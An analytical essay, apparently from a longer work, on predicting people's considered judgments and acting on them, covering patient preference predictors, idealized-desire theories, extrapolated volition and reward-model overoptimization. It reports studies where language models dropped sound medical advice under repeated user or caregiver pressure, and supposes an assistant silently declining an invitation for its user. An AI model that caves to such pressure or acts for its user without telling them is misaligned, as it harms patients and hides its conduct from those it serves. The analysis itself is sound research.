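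The nine reversals are hard to interpret because two different explanations would raise the agreement score equally. The agent may have pointed out something that participants had overlooked and were glad to consider, or it may have talked them out of a sound decision with a fluent argument.

### Dilemmas, free text and twelve pairs

A study from August 2026 compared a model with surrogates, using 12 pairs of patients and surrogates. The model learned from the patients' responses to dilemmas set in a specific context and from what they wrote in their own words. It predicted 81.7% of the patients' decisions, while surrogates predicted 55.0% on their own and 61.7% with the model's help. Using the dilemmas and free text made the model 15 points more accurate than using only ratings of the patients' values.

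A likely reason for the 15 points is that ratings don't show what a person would give up. Ruth might rate both independence and a long life at 9 out of 10, but that doesn't show whether she would accept five more years in a nursing home. A dilemma makes her choose, and free text lets her add a condition that no scale includes, such as that she would accept the nursing home if her friends could come and play there.

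The Singapore participants' responses fit this explanation. They said that details of the scenario had influenced 57 of their 75 decisions. The activities they valued stayed much the same from round to round, but nine of the 15 revised at least one preference, mostly their goals of care or how much pain and cost they would accept. One participant lowered the ratings for both pain and cost from 5 to 1 after a scenario about moving to a nursing home. A model that had only the first ratings would have been wrong about this person's preferences from then on.

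A study of twelve pairs is too small to settle much. The three percentages are consistent with a total of 60 decisions, five per pair. Even if all 60 were independent, the 95% interval would be about 70% to 89% for the model and about 42% to 67% for unaided surrogates. Decisions by the same patient are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The model's lead over these surrogates is large enough to take seriously, but the surrogates also did much worse than the 68% typical of earlier studies. With help, the surrogates got four more decisions right, which could easily be chance.

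The small improvement, if real, is a problem for the usual plan of letting a predictor advise the family. The surrogates would have done far better by copying the model, but they may have distrusted it or decided on other grounds. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of a predictor, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen.

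Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that an accurate predictor might oblige families and doctors to follow it, even when they believe something else would be better for the patient. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) replies to criticisms of the P4 that its use should be optional and that people should remain responsible for the decision. Optional use protects the family's role but probably gives up some of the accuracy that justified building the predictor.

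Earp and colleagues also overstate how accurate such predictors already are. They suggest that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve, and take the figure from the early version of the interview study by Park and colleagues. In that study, the predictions exactly matched people's answers on just under 70% of survey questions, which was 85% of the rate at which people matched their own answers when retested. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of Earp's coauthors, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.

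### Whether a personal predictor is unnecessary or unhelpful

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that the P4 fails whatever evidence the patient leaves behind. Suppose Ruth once wrote to a friend that she would never want a ventilator after a bad stroke. Her brother could read the message himself and see when she wrote it and whether she was joking. Fine-tuning would remove that context, so the predictor would be unnecessary and worse than the original message. Now suppose Ruth left only shopping lists and notes about rehearsals. The model would still produce an answer, perhaps in something like her voice, but it would be predicting from patterns in the general population.

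Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would find relevant statements in the patient's records and show them word for word, with the date and source, sorted by whether they favor the treatment. The family and doctors would then decide what the statements mean.

The warning about missing evidence is well founded, since simulations of people fall back on generic answers when they have too little information. But evidence can bear on a decision without settling it. Ruth may have told one friend that she dreads being a burden, told another that she has seen patients recover from strokes that looked hopeless, and written that she could bear most things if she could still hear music. A search tool could find all three remarks, but someone would still have to weigh them, and relatives have a poor record at this. In the cancer experiments, GPT-4 predicted the new answers better than chance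 even though none of the earlier choices answered the new question. Whether a model can weigh a real person's scattered remarks better than a relative can is the main open question, and the twelve pairs offer only early, weak evidence.

Earp and colleagues had already answered a similar worry before Marchegiani's paper appeared. It came from Starke and Jox, who expected a P4 to repeat the most common view in its training data. Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem, because developers can control how strongly the patient's own data influence the model, and say that only testing will show how well this works. One simple test would be to run the model on Ruth's case without her data. If the answer stayed the same, the family would have little reason to treat it as evidence about Ruth in particular.

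They also suggest that the predictor could show its evidence, such as a 1990 email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to live like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. When such an email exists, the family could judge it for themselves, which would address much of Marchegiani's concern.

Some critics would rather spend the money on advance directives. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of effort have persuaded few people to write one. They also cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning makes treatment more likely to match patients' goals.

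### No one can check the answer

Nobody can ask a patient who has lost capacity whether the model's prediction was right. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ever find out. A patient who recovers may answer differently than they would have before, since illness can change what people value. Earp and colleagues accept this, but point out that a relative's guess is equally hard to check. They propose comparing methods on people who can still answer, ideally including some who are close to losing capacity.

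This makes the comparison between predictors and relatives fair, but it does not detect a shared error. If people's hypothetical answers differ from their real choices, a model trained on those answers would reproduce the difference and score well for doing so.

The answers may also rest on mistakes. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, found that older Swiss adults who overestimate how many people survive resuscitation are more likely to want it. If a model predicts that such a person would want resuscitation, it matches their answer, but the person might refuse if they knew the true odds.

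The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether the P4 should predict the choice a person would actually make or the one that best fits their values. Earp and colleagues choose the second. On their view, if a patient's terror of needles would have led them to refuse a drug they needed, the P4 should not recommend refusal. This brings the prediction much closer to a considered judgment. It also means the accuracy figures no longer measure success, because a predictor that correctly set the fear aside would be marked wrong on every test described above.

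### The right answer for the wrong reasons

The objection that started the debate would apply even to a predictor that was never wrong. If respecting Ruth means deciding for her on grounds she would recognize, a correct answer derived from correlations may not respect her. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody holds relatives to this standard. If a grandfather has told his family that he wants no treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, they respect him by following his wish, whether or not they know his reasons.

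The reply works best when the evidence is the person's own statement. It works less well when a model infers a wish the person never expressed, because then only the inference connects the decision to them. The model also needs the person's reasons to predict accurately. If it has learned that they refuse something but not why, it will keep predicting refusal after that reason no longer applies.

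Funer and Hempeler raise a different objection, which they take from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. A person who signs an advance directive is making a choice, as well as giving evidence of what they would choose. A prediction, however accurate, is not a choice made by that person. This objection matters less for the five-step argument, which concerns what is good for Ruth, than for medicine, where doctors need someone's authority to act.

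One proposal would give the prediction that authority while Ruth is still well. The bioethicists Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest that a P4 could draft a directive for the person to correct and approve. Ruth could then catch its errors herself, and the directive would be her own decision. But the participants in Singapore accepted the agent's recommendation in nine of the 19 cases where it contradicted them, so Ruth should write down her own answers before she reads the draft.

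## Predicting what the person would judge after reflection

Step 3 of the argument requires a model to predict judgments that the person has not made yet. A model could match everything Ruth says over lunch about the management post and still mispredict her judgment after a month of reflection.

To predict the later judgment, a model has to predict what Ruth would learn in that month and how it would change her mind. Its developer also has to decide which changes count as reflection. Changes that come from going over the household accounts and talking with former colleagues count, but those caused by poor sleep or her employer's flattery don't, even though they could alter her answer just as much.

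### A better-informed version of the person

*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) describes how acquiring information can change a person, which is a problem for theories that count only informed desires. If an uneducated laborer had learned mathematics and felt the joy of proving theorems, he might want a difficult problem to work on. That desire is little evidence of what would be good for him as he is.

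Peter Railton's solution was to treat the informed version of a person as an ideal adviser to the actual one. On his account, a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they looked at their present situation with full and vivid information and reasoned about it without error. The informed laborer would probably not want his actual self to want a theorem to prove, but might want him to want evening classes.

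The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar idea as a goal for an extremely advanced AI system. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains it with an example. A friend asks you for orange juice, but the refrigerator contains only lemonade. You imagine what your friend would want if they knew this, and bring the lemonade. You have extrapolated your friend's volition by running your model of how they decide with better information.

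For one person, Yudkowsky's extrapolation adds three things. The first is knowledge, as in the lemonade example. The second is exposure to more arguments. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might stop wanting it after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. The third is self-knowledge and, to some degree, self-control. Someone who believes they campaign against green shoes out of kindness might change their mind after seeing how much they are motivated by bitterness toward the people who wear them.

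A system with a learned model of Ruth could try to do the same by correcting the beliefs in the model, adding arguments, and running it again. This would work only if the system had already separated her values from her beliefs and mistakes, which it cannot do from her behavior alone.

Railton's account defines a person's good, while Yudkowsky's proposal, as a goal for AI, is a procedure for finding out what to do. A definition has to be right in every possible case, but it can be right even if nobody could ever discover what an ideal adviser would want. A procedure can be useful despite occasional errors, as long as someone can carry it out. If no mind could ever be fully informed, Railton's definition would face a serious problem, but giving the model of Ruth somewhat better information might still improve on her answer at lunch. If the procedure requires too much computation or the model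 is too crude, that is a problem only for the procedure. Arbital describes Yudkowsky's proposal as far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI, partly because even phrases such as "know more" seem complicated and value-laden.

### Why better information should count

David Enoch asked why anyone who bases a person's good on their desires should use idealized desires instead of actual ones. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) summarizes his argument and tries to answer it. Enoch compares idealizing desires to maintaining a watch. Cleaning a watch and charging its battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so the watch might be wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and cleaning the watch could not make it more accurate. Similarly, improving Ruth's judgment makes sense if her good is a fact that her judgment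 might miss. But subjectivists hold that her desires determine her good, so they seem to have no reason to prefer improved desires to the ones she has.

Few subjectivists want to rely on actual desires. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) makes a related point about morality, that if disapproving of something were enough to make it wrong for you, you could never be mistaken and reflection would be pointless. Enoch accepts that idealized desires give more plausible answers, but objects that getting the wanted answers is not enough to justify a theory.

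Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture is for the option as the person imagines it, not as it is. The woman wants a happy marriage that this man cannot give her. Idealization corrects her picture of the marriage, and there are facts about what the marriage would be like even if no independent fact makes it good or bad for her. Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester can vary the order of the flavors and have the person clear their palate between them without any view about which flavor the person should prefer. Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

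Sobel's reply seems convincing for choices like Ruth's, but it does not justify everything on Yudkowsky's list. It supports giving Ruth an accurate picture of life as a manager, including how she would feel about a week of staffing meetings. It does not obviously support giving her more self-control or exposing her to thousands of arguments, unless these would make the picture more accurate. Sobel mentions another possible reason, that desires formed with true beliefs are more rational, but does not rely on it.

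### Whether one mind could compare the lives

In the 1990s, Sobel and the philosopher Connie Rosati both argued that no single adviser could have an accurate picture of every life a person might lead. Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. Someone could not compare all the first kisses they might have had by experiencing them one after another, because after the first they would already have been kissed.

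Sobel considered an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. He doubted that this adviser could judge the lives fairly, because remembering a life after many others is unlike living it. The process might also drive the adviser insane, or lead the adviser to conclude that an ordinary person, whose life is so limited by comparison, would be better off dead.

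Rosati's version of the argument concerns personality. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains that choosing licorice ice cream over peach does not change a person's tastes, but someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who fully appreciated both lives would have to be so changeable that they had no personality of their own from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. Norlin also points out that the argument affects only theories requiring the adviser to know everything about the options, not theories requiring only what the person is capable of knowing.

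That weaker requirement is enough for the management post. Ruth already knows the nurse's life, and the manager's life is similar enough that she could understand it from a week of shadowing and some honest conversations. The objection is more serious for a system that tries to find the best of all the lives Ruth could lead.

Rosati also asked why a person should care what the adviser wants. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of them would want them to. Shemmer describes an adviser who undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require. The adviser then wants the actual person to convert too, which may be unreasonable from that person's point of view. Rosati raised a related objection, that such theories identify people with their current motivations and so cannot help them decide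 what kind of person to be. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among their motivations, so an adviser would take them into account.

Shemmer also objects that Railton does not say what standard the adviser should use. An adviser who has developed a fine palate may want expensive wine for themselves but realize that the actual person would not enjoy it enough to justify the price. To adjust the advice, the adviser needs some idea of what is good for the actual person, which is what the theory was supposed to define. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent has the same problem, since benevolence means promoting someone's well-being.

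Shemmer instead suggests that the adviser should give only advice they could justify, at least in principle, to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. This limits advice to what the adviser can reliably convey, and Shemmer concludes that the resulting theory does not match our ordinary idea of well-being. The restriction could still be useful in practice. If a system predicts that Ruth would come to favor the management post but cannot explain why to her or to a colleague she trusts, she has little reason to act on the prediction.

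### Experiences that change what a person values

Some choices are harder to understand in advance than a change of job. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and having it changes their core preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many of life's most important decisions involve such experiences.

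The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies. Harman argues that people who have helped raise a much younger sibling already have some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul answers that parenthood may not be transformative for these people, because they had the relevant experience earlier. Kind thinks that someone with a good enough imagination could work up gradually from babysitting to imagining being a parent. Arpaly also blames poor imagination, along with people's overconfidence in their ability to imagine. For example, a depressed person's family may fail to understand the depression because they don't believe what the person tells them.

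If poor imagination is the main obstacle, a model could help. Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to foster a child. A language model trained on accounts by many foster parents could predict things about her daily life that would not occur to her. But an argument by Moss shows why those accounts may not be enough. Suppose half of the people who have given birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who declined an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one should not put her own chance of finding it miraculous at 50%. If she does not know which group she belongs to, she cannot rely on either figure. Similarly, a model can predict Ruth's experience of fostering from other people's reports only if it can identify which of them she resembles in the ways that matter. A detailed model of Ruth has an advantage here, but it may not be possible to tell which of her traits will matter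 until after the child arrives.

Even a perfect forecast would not settle which preferences should guide a decision that will change them, a question Sebo and Paul (2019) raise in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*. A model might correctly predict that Ruth would decide against fostering after a month of careful thought, and that if she fostered anyway, she would be glad of it two years later after thinking just as carefully. Both predictions are about her considered judgments, and no further information about Ruth would determine which one the model should follow.

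### When the order of arguments decides the answer

A person's reflection can have more than one outcome even without a transformative experience. Suppose Ruth receives two sets of reading about the management post. One set gives reasons to take it: people die when services are badly run, the pay is better, and district nursing is hard on the knees. The other supports staying, with letters from grateful patients and interviews with managers who miss nursing. Both sets are accurate, and she will read all of both.

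Suppose Ruth starts at zero, and a positive score means she favors the post. Each set moves her four points in its direction if she has no view yet, but only two if it goes against the view she already holds.

| Order of reading | Score after first set | Score after second set | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post, then nursing | +4 | +4 − 2 = +2 | Takes the post |
| Nursing, then post | −4 | −4 + 2 = −2 | Stays a nurse |

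The order does not change the outcome if one set is strong enough. If the case for nursing is worth nine points, Ruth stays a nurse either way, with a final score of −0.5 or −7. Let the two sets have strengths *a* and *b*, and let *d* be the fraction of its strength that a set keeps when it goes against her view. The order decides the outcome whenever *a*/*b* is between *d* and 1/*d*, here between one half and two. Order therefore matters most for evenly balanced choices, which are also the ones a person is most likely to want help with.

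If the discount is a bias that an ideal Ruth would not have, removing it leaves her score at zero, which ends the disagreement but does not produce a decision. But she may not be making a mistake. If she reads about badly run services first, she may come to see organization as part of caring for patients, so that the managers' regrets later sound like nostalgia. If she reads the letters first, she may come to value particular patients so much that figures about whole services no longer persuade her. Either way, she ends up with the same information and can defend her view.

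Contributors to alignment forums have made the same criticism of Yudkowsky's proposal. They add that even someone's mood when they hear an argument could affect which arguments they come to trust. Defenders reply that a process with several possible results may still be worth using if all those results are good.

If Ruth has several ideal selves, a model needs some way to choose among them. The most obvious choice is the one most like Ruth today. But the reason for idealizing was that Ruth today may be wrong, and several ideal selves may be equally close to her. Another proposal is to let them vote. Imagine five ideal selves who choose between the post, nursing, and teaching student nurses:

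- Two rank the post first, teaching second and nursing last.
- Two rank nursing first, teaching second and the post last.
- One ranks teaching first, the post second and nursing last.

If only first choices count, the post and nursing tie with two votes each. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, teaching wins with six points, against five for the post and four for nursing. The result depends on the voting rule. Ruth might also reasonably be unmoved by a compromise that almost none of her ideal selves would have chosen.

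It seems better to let the actual Ruth choose which ideal self to trust. People already do something like this when they turn down a powerful job because they do not want to become the kind of person who succeeds in it. This gives the last word to the least informed version of Ruth, but her ignorance can do less damage at this stage because every candidate is already well informed and coherent. The proposal gives a definite answer only if her choice does not itself depend on the order in which she meets the candidates.

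Adding more idealization may not remove this kind of dependence. An ambitious chief executive's memoir might contain nothing false and still make almost everyone who reads it ambitious. Ruth does not want to become ambitious, but she would approve of the change afterward. Whoever defines her ideal self has to decide whether that self has read the memoir.

Giving the ideal Ruth full information might avoid singling out the memoir, but a mind that had absorbed everything might be so unlike Ruth that its wishes would mean nothing to her, and it would still have to weigh her conflicting values. Ruth could decide for herself, but she may be undecided or choose badly. Asking what an ideal Ruth would decide is circular, and even a process that brainwashed her would leave her approving of it. For these reasons, it probably makes more sense to treat ideal selves as possible advisers, whom Ruth can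 trust to different degrees, than to treat their judgments as hidden facts about what she really values.

### What the model should predict

If a person's verdict after reflection depends on the order in which they consider things, a model could predict one verdict, a spread of verdicts, or the outcome of a procedure the person has chosen.

A single verdict is easy to use, and it is appropriate when nearly every reasonable way of reflecting leads to the same conclusion. On Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes that a system act where different people's extrapolated wishes agree and leave things alone where they do not. The same rule suits one person. If every extrapolated version of Ruth wants to keep playing music, an assistant can look for ways to protect the quartet, but if they disagree about the post, it should leave that decision to her.

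A developer could find a spread by running the model many times with the same material in different orders. Suppose Ruth takes the post in 60% of the runs. The model may have too little evidence about her, in which case the figure should be about 60% whichever case she reads first, and better evidence should move it toward 0% or 100%. Or her answer may really depend on the order. The model might then predict that she takes the post 95% of the time if she reads the case for it first and 25% of the time if she reads the case for nursing first, which also averages 60%. More evidence about Ruth would not change this average much.

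The developer would also need to check that the effect comes from Ruth and not from the model. The order of the life stories affected GPT-5.4's direct answers much more than it affected people's, so a simulated Ruth could easily be more sensitive to order than the real one.

The third option is to ask Ruth now how she would want to make the decision. She might choose to sleep on it, spend a week with a manager, and talk to two former colleagues, one who is happy in the job and one who left. The model would then predict what she would conclude. This fits the definition of a considered judgment, which requires reflection of a kind the person accepts. It also leaves less to philosophical argument, since Ruth can say today which procedure she wants. Chance could still affect her verdict under that procedure, so the model should predict a spread of verdicts rather than a single one.

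### Testing predictions of reflection

None of the best available tests of personal models examined whether a model can forecast a person's considered judgment. The survey and life-story experiments used quick answers. The Singapore study of resuscitation decisions came closer, because participants read an agent's reasons before giving a final answer, but the agent did not predict which participants its reasons would persuade.

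It is also unclear how often reflection changes a decision. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) measured how people weigh strong evidence against less reliable social information in morally charged situations. More reflective people differed in how they looked for information, but not in what they decided. The comparison is between different people, so it does not show what happens when one person reflects for longer. Still, it suggests that a study might need many participants to find enough people who change their minds.

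A direct test would have people choose between two lives, record a model's forecast of their considered judgment, and then give them a month to reflect in a way they had agreed to before choosing again. A second group would choose again after a month without being prompted to reflect, because people sometimes answer the same question differently anyway, as the repeated life-story choices showed.

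Suppose 60 out of 100 people repeat their choice after reflecting. Assume, as in the analysis of the life stories, that each answer matches the preference behind it 85% of the time. Someone whose preference stayed the same would then repeat their answer 74.5% of the time, and someone whose preference reversed would repeat it 25.5% of the time. If *r* is the share of people whose preference reversed, then

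0.60 = 0.745(1 − *r*) + 0.255*r*,

which gives *r* ≈ 0.30. So 40 people changed their answer, but only about 30 changed their mind.

A model that assumed reflection changes nothing would match 60 of the later answers, and a perfect forecast would match 85, so a model that matched 70 would have closed two fifths of the gap. If reflection also made people's answers less noisy, a perfect forecast would match more than 85. The researchers should also give the material to different people in different orders, to see whether the model correctly predicts how the order affects their answers.

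### A correct prediction that misses the person's good

A model could predict someone's judgments accurately and still serve them badly. Suppose a woman called Dora left school at 11 to look after her brothers. At 60 she says she never wanted more, and that books are not for people like her. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person has scaled it down to fit what was available. A model that predicted Dora's answer perfectly would never suggest that she take a class. Reflection might not help much, because the same upbringing could affect which kinds of reflection she accepts. She may think it ungrateful to question her life, and trust only the people who taught her to think so.

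On an objective-list view, learning is good for people whatever they think of it, so Dora has missed something valuable and the model has missed it too. A subjectivist can agree in many such cases. Sobel points out that a person who has never tasted pineapple may not want it and still benefit from eating it, if they would love it once they tried it. Dora has never had a good teacher, so her dislike of books may rest on a false picture of what reading would be like for her. More self-knowledge might also show her that she learned to want less in order to avoid disappointment.

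If Dora tries a class, understands how her preferences formed, and still prefers her garden, the subjectivist will say that the garden is better for her. A preference is not discredited just because it formed by adapting to limited options. A violist who loses a finger and comes to love conducting has also adapted to what is available, but few people would say that the new love does not count. For the subjectivist, insisting that Dora would be better off reading replaces her good with someone else's. This reply is strongest when she has had a real chance to try the alternative, which a model that only simulates the class cannot give her.

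A related worry is that people may develop less because they get exactly what they want. *An immediate danger from AI*, an essay by a professor, considers students who have AI do their coursework. The essay holds that it is good for people to get both what they want and what helps them become better people, but these conflict if students would rather have a quick credential than an education. It also raises a more charitable possibility, that many students do value learning but give in to temptation or fear falling behind classmates who cheat. Nobody can directly observe which is true of a student.

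On the charitable explanation, a model of students' considered judgments would do better than one of their present preferences, because it would predict that they want to learn. The essay suggests that such students might agree to changes that remove the temptation. An assistant could test this by offering in September to refuse to write any essays for them in November. Accepting would be some evidence that a student values the education. If a student understands what they would miss and still declines, a subjectivist assistant would write the student's essay, and someone with an objective-list view would say the assistant had harmed the student.

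## Letting a system act on the model

Step 4 of the argument requires a system to act on what it has learned about a person, and an accurate model does not guarantee this. Ruth's assistant might correctly predict that she would refuse overtime on a Thursday, then accept it for her because her employer's request was the latest message it received. The accuracy tests so far do not measure whether the model determines what the system does.

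### Understanding values and caring about them

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warned for years that a goal can go badly wrong by leaving out something people want. For example, someone who asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building does not want the genie to throw her out of it. GPT-4 seemed to avoid this kind of mistake, and some people asked whether MIRI should now think alignment was easier than it had expected.

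In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) paraphrases MIRI as replying that nobody doubted an advanced AI would understand human values, and that the hard part was always getting it to care about them.

Barnett answers that this leaves out a third problem, value identification, which MIRI had also described as hard. Solving it means producing something that people can query to learn how good any outcome would be. This takes more than understanding what people value, because a system could understand that but lie about it or stay silent. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions, so Barnett thinks it is probably on the way to solving this problem about as well as an average person could. Barnett does not argue that GPT-4 cares about human values. A year later, Barnett restated the main point as a claim about behavior, saying that language models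 usually do what the user meant rather than follow instructions with rigid literalness.

The third problem matters for step 4 because engineers can use a model they can query. They could have it score each plan before Ruth's assistant acts, or train the assistant on its answers. But they would still have to make the assistant follow the scores.

Defenders of MIRI's position expect trouble here. They argue that false beliefs make a system worse at almost every task, so training on almost any task tends to correct them, whereas a system with the wrong goal may predict the world as well as one with the right goal. Critics reply that developers decide what training rewards, and can penalize bad actions as easily as bad predictions. The critics seem right about bad actions that somebody notices. If Ruth rates her assistant every evening, training will discourage it from booking Thursday shifts.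 But if it turned down an invitation to play without telling her, she would give it the same rating as if it hadn't.

### What determines a system's advice

Two studies from 2026 examined whether language models act on a person's values after someone has stated them. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) gave four models two medical cases, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort. Each case ended either with one of 12 statements by the patient, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life, or with no stated preference. The models recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

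The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the scale's four-point range. For the eight statements that implied a direction, the ratings moved in that direction between 62.5% and 100% of the time.

A small shift is not necessarily a fault, because some preferences should have little effect on how a doctor treats chest discomfort, and a model that starts at 2 can move down by only one point. The models' starting points are more worrying. With no stated preference, two models averaged 2.0 and another averaged 3.5. This 1.5-point gap is larger than the average effect of the patient's values on any model, so in these cases the advice depended more on which model the clinic used than on what the patient wanted. Such a default works as a foreign objective, even if no developer chose it. But the evidence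 is thin, because Basu used only two cases, ran each combination once, and relied on the models' ratings of their own advice.

Basu also tried six changes to the instructions on one model, GPT-5.2. Making it list the patient's values first slightly reduced the average shift. Making it score each treatment against those values raised the number of statements that moved in the right direction from four to five out of eight. None of the changes had a statistically significant effect.

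Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, studied models that began with appropriate advice and then abandoned it. They wrote 450 cases from clinical guidelines and had a language model play the user for up to five turns. In 112 cases about older adults, the user was either the patient or the patient's adult child. The user either stated no preference or kept asking for a clinically worse option. The table gives the share of cases in which the advice had become inappropriate by each turn, averaged over seven models. It includes only cases that the model had answered appropriately when the user stated no preference.

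| Turn | Patient, no preference | Patient wants the worse option | Caregiver, no preference | Caregiver wants the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 6.4% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 23.8% | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| 3 | 9.7% | 35.3% | 9.6% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 45.3% | 15.2% | 44.7% |

Most of the failures came when the user repeated the request after the first answer. In one of the study's cases about children, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly advised against acid-suppressing medicine for a healthy baby who often spat up. The parent reported no new symptoms, but because the parent asked again, the model set out terms for a two-week trial of the medicine, while still explaining its risks.

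A patient who wants the clinically worse option may have good reasons, and guidelines are not the final authority on what is good for that patient. Some of the changes in advice could therefore have served what the patient would judge good on reflection. This reasoning does not apply when a caregiver asks, because the preference is then the caregiver's. Yet the models changed their advice about equally often in both situations. If Ruth needed physiotherapy after a fall and her brother grew tired of driving her there, an assistant like this might recommend that she stop.

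The true effect may be smaller than the table suggests. The language model that judged the advice found that the worse preference raised failures by 47 percentage points on a subset of conversations. Two medical trainees who reviewed the same conversations found increases of 20 and 17 points. A caregiver's preference raised failures by 59 points for Claude Sonnet 5 but by only 6 for Muse Spark 1.3, so developers can apparently build systems that are much harder to sway.

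### Learned faces and fragile values

Suppose engineers solved this problem and Ruth's assistant always acted on its model of her. Any error in the model could then affect her life directly, so we need to know how accurate the model has to be.

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving out a single component could ruin the result. A powerful system that had learned everything people value except variety might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks right. But systems that learn faces from many photographs almost never leave out the nose. If a system learned values as well as others have learned faces, its errors might be too small to matter.

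Grace also points out that one person could reach somewhat different values depending on how their reflection went. Ruth might choose either job depending on what she read first. If the model's errors were no larger than the differences between her own possible conclusions, she would have little reason to complain about them.

Critics object that a face generator only has to produce typical faces, while a system meant to improve on what people do for themselves has to find unusually good plans. The equivalent task for faces is searching for the image that a face detector scores highest, and that image generally does not look like a face.

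The two sides have different kinds of small error in mind. If a score is never wrong by more than some amount *ε*, the highest-scoring option is worth at most 2*ε* less than the best one, because its own score can be at most *ε* too high and the best option's at most *ε* too low. An error that is small only on average gives no such guarantee. Grace recalls seeing a generated face made of neon green goo. One such face among thousands does little harm to someone browsing at random, but a search for the highest score will find it if the detector scores it highest.

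### Choosing the best of 1,000 plans

A simple calculation shows how much ordinary errors worsen a system's choices. Suppose Ruth's assistant compares 1,000 plans for her coming year. A plan's true value is how good she would judge it on reflection. The true values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The assistant sees only a score for each plan, equal to the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *σ*, and picks the plan with the highest score.

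The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + *σ*²), so the winning score averages 3.24 × √(1 + *σ*²). On average, a fraction 1/(1 + *σ*²) of a score reflects true value, so the chosen plan's true value averages 3.24/√(1 + *σ*²).

| Standard deviation of the error | Score of the chosen plan | True value of the chosen plan | Plans out of 1,000 better than this value |
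|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | none |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | about 2 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | about 11 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | about 74 |

These results favor Grace. Even when the errors vary as much as the true values, the assistant picks a plan better than almost 99% of the others. Searching more plans also continues to help. With an error of 1, the best-scoring of 10 plans is worth 1.1 on average, and the best-scoring of 1,000 is worth 2.3.

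However, the plan the assistant chooses will be worth less than its score, 2.3 rather than 4.6. This matters when the alternative is something Ruth already knows well. If her present routine is worth 3, an assistant that relies on the scores will replace it and leave her worse off by 0.7. A developer who knew the size of the error could prevent this by halving every new plan's score before comparing it with the routine. The ranking of the new plans would stay the same, but usually none would score high enough to justify the change.

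### Rare, very large errors

The calculation assumed that very large errors almost never happen. Suppose instead that the ordinary error has a standard deviation of 0.5, but one plan in 1,000 also has a gross error in its score. For example, a plan might double-book Ruth for a whole summer, and the model might score this as a full social life. Assume that a gross error is unrelated to a plan's true value and always raises its score above that of every plan without one. Whenever the search includes a plan with a gross error, the assistant will pick one, and its true value will be 0 on average.

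| Plans compared | True value of the choice, ordinary errors only | True value of the choice, with gross errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 0.0 |

When some scores contain gross errors, the assistant does best by comparing a little over 100 plans. Comparing more than that makes its choice worse, even though the scores of the chosen plans keep rising. Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem, because a random sample of 100 plans has a 90% chance of containing no gross errors.

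Researchers study this problem in reward models, which are trained to predict how good people will find an answer. A common method generates *N* answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this method when an answer's true value has an upper limit and the reward model's errors are independent of that value. As *N* grows, the chosen answer keeps getting better if the errors are normally distributed, but if they are heavy-tailed, with extreme values much more common, its average true value eventually falls back to that of an answer picked at random.

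The result can be even worse than random if the errors in the scores vary more for bad answers than for good ones. This can happen even when the errors are normally distributed and the scores look accurate overall. In one simulation where the approach failed, the scores still had a rank accuracy of 83%.

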